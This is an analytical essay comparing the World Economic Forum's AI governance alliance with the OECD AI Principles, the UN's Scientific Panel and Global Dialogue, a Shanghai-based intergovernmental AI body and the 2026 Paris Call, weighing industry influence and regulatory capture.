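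The companies that build AI also gain a say in what counts as responsible practice. Their interest isn't necessarily cynical, because if Krishna was right that distrust holds back sales, developers have a commercial reason to want safeguards that work. But safeguards that reassure a buyer may do little for a job applicant whom the buyer's system rejects, since the applicant isn't the customer.

### The case for including industry

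Li argued for the Forum's approach in *Responsible AI governance can be achieved through multistakeholder collaboration*, written for the alliance's summit in November 2023. Governments had just signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and the G7 had agreed on a voluntary code for developers. She called such declarations necessary but not sufficient, and thought regulators were struggling to keep up.

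The case for involving companies because of their technical knowledge is strong for AI agents. What an agent can reach depends on protocols that companies design, such as Anthropic's standard for connecting agents to databases and other software, and Google's for letting agents delegate tasks to one another. Officials who wanted to write safeguards without the companies would first have to learn how these protocols work, and they would probably have to learn it from the companies.

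There is also some evidence that the Forum can respond quickly. Google released a protocol for payments by agents in September 2025, and the Forum's paper on agents discussed it that November. Few legislatures could have responded in two months, but the Forum's response was a white paper, and statutes take longer partly because people have to obey them.

The third argument is that companies will more readily apply a framework that they helped to write. This is plausible, because their staff already know the text and have agreed to its wording, but the Forum offers little evidence for it. On the alliance's front page, it counts "reports and frameworks" as tangible outcomes but names no member that changed its practice because of one. *AI Agents in Action* carries a disclaimer that its conclusions don't necessarily represent the views of the Forum's members, so taking part doesn't commit a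 company to anything. A company could also comply without changing its practice. IBM brought its existing ethics procedures to the 2021 alliance, and it would already have complied with a framework modelled on them.

### The case against

Fieldwork on the Forum lends some support to Gleckman's complaint that whoever convenes a group sets its agenda. Christina Garsten, an anthropologist, and Adrienne Sörbom, a sociologist, spent several years studying the Forum through interviews and observation at its events. In *Discreet Power* (2018), they argue that the Forum, which has no mandate to decide anything for states, gains influence by choosing whom to invite and what they discuss, then relying on participants to spread the ideas afterward. The book offers direct evidence about the Forum but appeared before any of its AI bodies existed. The alliance fits the description fairly well. The Forum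 convenes it, and its agenda has moved toward adoption as those workstreams have grown, without any public decision to change it.

Resources are unequal too, since a large consultancy can assign staff to a report for months and few charities or unions can. The McGovern grant shows, though, that the Forum can find sponsors for AI work besides its member companies. A trade union leader had a named seat on the 2021 steering committee. The Forum's current description of the frontier workstream mentions scientists, technical leaders and developers, but nobody who speaks for workers or the public. Such people may still belong to the alliance.

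Regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to control it, is the most serious charge and the hardest to prove. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States about how companies might achieve it. Fifteen named agenda-setting, 13 named advocacy, and seven described a subtler route in which officials defer to companies because of their status. A Forum alliance could plausibly enable both agenda-setting and this kind of deference, since it helps to define the problems and puts officials in the same room as prominent executives. But the study reports what experts believe about American policy, so it applies to the Forum only by analogy.

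The alliance makes no binding rules, so it cannot be subject to regulatory capture in the strict sense. Any harm would come later, if a regulator adopted its definitions or decided that voluntary safeguards made a law unnecessary. To show this, a researcher would have to find a rule that borrowed from an alliance report, and show that companies had secured weaker wording in that report than the regulator would otherwise have chosen. Working-group drafts and minutes would help a great deal, as would a list of members by sector.

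## How does the Forum differ from the OECD and the UN?

In 2016, Gleckman put eight questions to multistakeholder groups. Some of them could be answered for the alliance from a list of its members by sector or the minutes of its working groups. Three questions cover which kinds of participant a group admits, who picks the participating organisations, and what standards those organisations must meet. A fourth covers the balance of power inside the group. The others cover who defines the problem, where the money comes from, how the group makes decisions, and what its members owe to anyone outside it.

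These questions reduce to five tests, which also work for intergovernmental bodies. The balance of power has no separate test because it depends on who takes part, who pays and who decides. The table applies the tests to the Forum's AI alliance, the OECD (an organisation of 38 mostly rich states) and the UN's two new bodies on AI.

| Test | The Forum's AI alliance | OECD | UN Panel and Dialogue |
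|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the participants? | The Forum | States admit new members; advisory bodies pick their own delegates | Every state may attend the Dialogue and others register; the UN selects the Panel's experts |
| Who pays? | Mostly companies | Mostly member states | Mostly member states |
| Who decides? | The Forum and its project partners | Member states, by consensus | The General Assembly sets the mandates; two ambassadors write the Dialogue's summary |
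| What force does the result have? | None | No legal force, but states commit to it politically and report on it | None |
| To whom does the body answer? | The Forum's board of trustees | Member states | The General Assembly |

The OECD and the UN resemble the Forum in that they consult industry and most of what they produce on AI is soft law. But governments have the final say in both bodies, which they don't have in the alliance. *Generative AI Governance* (World Economic Forum, 2024), the alliance's briefing paper on regulation, attributes its conclusions to a process "facilitated and endorsed by the World Economic Forum". Officials could take part in that process, but no government had to approve the text.

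The OECD looks more like the Forum than like the UN in who it admits. *Dialogue as Governance* (Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) groups the OECD with the G7, the G20 and the Forum as "comparatively exclusive forums". A poor country outside the OECD can sign up to its AI Principles but had no vote on them.

### The OECD: companies advise and states adopt

The OECD Council, on which every member state has a seat, adopted the AI Principles in May 2019. Six non-members, including Argentina and Brazil, signed up at the same time. The text contains five principles, such as transparency and accountability, for those who build or run AI systems, and five recommendations to governments.

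More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society had worked on the content over the preceding months. Up to that point, the process resembled co-design at the Forum. Government delegates then negotiated the text in committee, and the Council adopted it by consensus, so any member state, but no company, could have blocked it.

The Council revised the Principles in May 2024, largely because of generative AI. The new version covers misinformation and calls for ways to override, repair or safely decommission a system that threatens to cause undue harm. The Council had already updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023, and the European Union's AI Act uses a very similar definition.

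Companies and civil society also have permanent channels for advising the OECD. Business at OECD represents employers' federations, and the Trade Union Advisory Committee represents unions. Two other bodies represent civil society and internet engineers on digital policy. All four comment on drafts and attend meetings but cannot vote. Lucia Russo of the OECD says in IGF's *High-level review of AI governance including the discussion* (2025), a transcript from the UN's Internet Governance Forum, that the OECD has worked with such multistakeholder groups since 2019.

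These advisory bodies choose their own delegates, so one of Gleckman's criticisms applies less to them. He found that in most multistakeholder groups the convener approaches individuals informally, and their own boards have seldom authorised them to speak for the organisation. A union delegate at the OECD, by contrast, reports back to the body that chose them.

The OECD gathers information from countries and companies separately. Governments supply details of their AI policies to an OECD database, which holds more than 1,000 policies, and the secretariat reports to the Council on how countries are applying the Principles. Companies report on a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023 under its Hiroshima process. Developers of advanced AI who follow the code are expected to assess and reduce risks and to disclose how they do so. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' answers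 to a questionnaire on the code, but it doesn't audit the answers.

These counts need the same caution as the Forum's. A database entry shows only that a government has a policy, and a completed questionnaire shows only that a company has described itself. There is better evidence that the Principles have influenced law. In the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript from July 2026, Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, says that Japan based its domestic guidelines and its national AI law on the Principles. He isn't neutral, since Japan is a keen promoter of the OECD's work, but he should know where his country's law came from. The Forum's closest equivalent is the British purchasing guidelines, which are not law.

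A state that has adopted an OECD Recommendation can be embarrassed in the Council if it ignores it, and its citizens can cite the text against it. Embarrassment is a weak sanction, but the OECD has no stronger one for AI. Participants in a Forum working group make no such commitment by joining.

### The UN's Scientific Panel

The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025 that created both the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to *UN AI Governance*, Global Partners Digital's guide for civil society, the resolution fulfilled a commitment states made in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024.

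The Panel has 40 independent experts, who assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks and present a report to the Dialogue each year. They do not make policy. The Secretary-General found candidates through an open call, as IISD reported, and the UN approved the members in 2026. The open call differs from the Forum's invitations, although the UN still chooses among the applicants.

The experts finished their first report in three months, according to *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. They warned that safeguards were failing to keep up with AI's capabilities, Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). A UN body can therefore write a report quickly once it is set up, but setting this one up took longer, and nearly two years passed between the Compact and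 the report.

### The 2026 Dialogue and its co-leads

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and most of the world's governments attended. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page counts delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations, whereas EJIL: Talk! reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The UN's attendance figures vary by source, as the Forum's membership figures do.

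The president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. For each of the four themes, they paired a government minister with a co-lead from outside government. In a letter of 8 June, the United Nations (2026) published the names and the criteria, which included expertise, regional balance and diversity of stakeholders. Nearly 200 people and organisations had submitted 366 expressions of interest.

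| Theme | Minister from | Co-lead from outside government |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | Gabon | Rashid Khan, co-founder of the AI company Yellow.ai |
| Gaps in access and capacity | Trinidad and Tobago | Jovan Kurbalija, DiploFoundation |
| Safety and compatible rules | Costa Rica | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI |
| Human rights and oversight | Spain | Linda Bonyo, Lawyers Hub Africa |

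Khan was the only co-lead from a company, though technology firms founded the Partnership on AI and belong to it. The co-leads opened the sessions and helped to finalise the programmes and record the main points. Khan told his session that states, industry, academia and civil society were meeting "on equal footing", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*. That was a fair description of a panel discussion, but not of the whole event, which had separate sessions for government statements. Under the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*, other participants could follow the first of these sessions but not take part in it.

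Companies did contribute useful practical knowledge to the UN. In his three minutes on a panel at the session on safety, Syed Ahmed of the IT firm Infosys said his company had tried to use AI to match up different countries' AI rules and had found it hard. He said that under an ISO standard, transparency means being able to explain a model, while under the EU's law it means producing logs and other evidence.

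The agenda was also wider than the alliance's. None of the alliance's seven workstreams is about the concentration of power in AI, but Costa Rica's minister raised it in the same session. She said the United States held about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China another 15 per cent. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* includes the power of a few technology companies among the concerns that civil society had long raised.

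### Who had the final say in Geneva?

States created the Dialogue and can change or abolish it, but they did not negotiate its result. The two co-chairs wrote an 18-page summary, released on 8 September. Global Partners Digital points out that an unnegotiated text carries less political weight. In this respect the Dialogue was closer to a Forum event than it appears in the table, because the conveners of both decide what the meeting concluded. Unlike with a Forum event, however, 193 states had a say in who convened the Dialogue.

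The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of convergence in the summary: AI holds promise if people weigh its opportunities against its risks; countries need more computing power, data and skills; human rights, especially children's, need protection; and no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Hardly anyone would oppose these points. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij argues that the UN's main strength, its inclusion of every country, makes the process legitimate but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every country will accept.

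Agreement between governments can be very limited, as it was on human rights. EJIL: Talk! found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. In CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups asked for the summary to include bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and several other uses of AI, but the four areas of convergence contain no such bans.

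Industry got an outcome closer to its wishes. The CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, had urged the Dialogue to share good practice and avoid "prescriptive or centralized governance frameworks". But states had already limited the Dialogue to discussion in their resolution the previous August, so the outcome does not show that the companies influenced it.

Like the Forum, the UN tends to count activity. At the Dialogue, officials launched an expanded catalogue of more than 1,000 AI initiatives across the UN system. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, only 87 of these involved more than one UN body, and a UNESCO official acknowledged that training and outcome reporting were limited compared with tools and research.

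### The 2019 partnership

The UN and the Forum are partners as well as alternatives. In June 2019, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Klaus Schwab signed a framework for cooperation on the UN's 2030 development goals. The framework covers finance, climate, health, digital cooperation, gender equality, and education and skills, but it gives the Forum no vote in any UN body.

That September, more than 400 civil society organisations signed an open letter asking Guterres to end the agreement. They argued that it gave company leaders privileged access to the UN and amounted to corporate capture. The UN does not seem to have answered the letter in detail. Guterres had given his reasons for the agreement at the signing, describing it as rooted in UN norms and values and calling the private sector's role invaluable.

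He explained what the UN wants from companies but not what companies get from the UN, which was the complaint. Access can matter without a vote, as the critics of the AI alliance also argue. But on AI, there is little public sign that the Forum received special treatment. States negotiated the Dialogue's mandate among themselves, and none of the four co-leads represented the Forum. This is only weak evidence against special treatment, because private access would leave few traces in a programme or a resolution.

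### A new organisation for states only

*Everybody's Business* argued that coalitions of the willing and able could make progress where universal agreement fails. Two agreements from the second half of 2026 help test this claim, and neither came out of the Forum.

On 16 July, nine days after the Dialogue closed, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. China had proposed it a year earlier. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Guterres attended the ceremony. China describes the organisation's purpose as international cooperation and global governance in AI.

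The founders did not wait for universal agreement, so in that sense the 2010 report was right. But they created an intergovernmental body by treaty, the slow method that coalitions were supposed to make less necessary. At least 29 governments evidently still want an AI organisation whose members are states. Some of them also use the Forum, including Brazil and Serbia, which have both had centres in its network. They may look to the Forum for help with projects and to an intergovernmental body for representation. The agreement is recent, so it is too early to know whether the new organisation will change any country's rules.

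### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is closer to the kind of coalition the Forum had in mind, because companies signed it alongside governments. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

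Other lists of signatories differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six states and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) gives the same figures, names four civil society organisations that also signed, and reports that the declaration remains open to others. Late signatures would explain the extra states but not the missing company.

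The signatories agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to have mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. These commitments are much more specific than the four areas of convergence from Geneva, which supports the argument for coalitions.

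Some of the promises are less demanding than they first appear. Developers will support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with their existing arrangements, so a company may be able to comply without changing what it does. Stanciuc notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA criticised it as weak.

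The absence of the United States, China, Google and Meta from the signatories matters more. By the Costa Rican minister's figures, the United States and China account for about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest known clusters. A coalition can go ahead without those who disagree, and agreement is then easier to reach, but it is less useful because the coalition can't make rules for them.

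Company membership partly solves this problem. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed although their government didn't. The nine states could not have used a treaty among themselves to obtain promises from these companies about training and internal use in the United States. This is probably the best argument for the Forum's model in any of these cases. However, the signatories also agreed to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Governments therefore keep the final say on standards, and where a government sets none, that commitment adds little.

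The Forum's main asset is its ability to get heads of government and chief executives to a meeting, but Macron had the standing to bring these parties together without it. The declaration credits earlier work by the G7, the Seoul AI summit and the UN Security Council, among others, and does not mention the Forum. Six weeks earlier, AI companies had signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves after a meeting at the White House, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). Presidents can form a coalition themselves when AI safety is urgent enough for them to host the meeting. The Forum has more to offer on subjects that no president would hold a summit about, such as how a city's metro should buy software.
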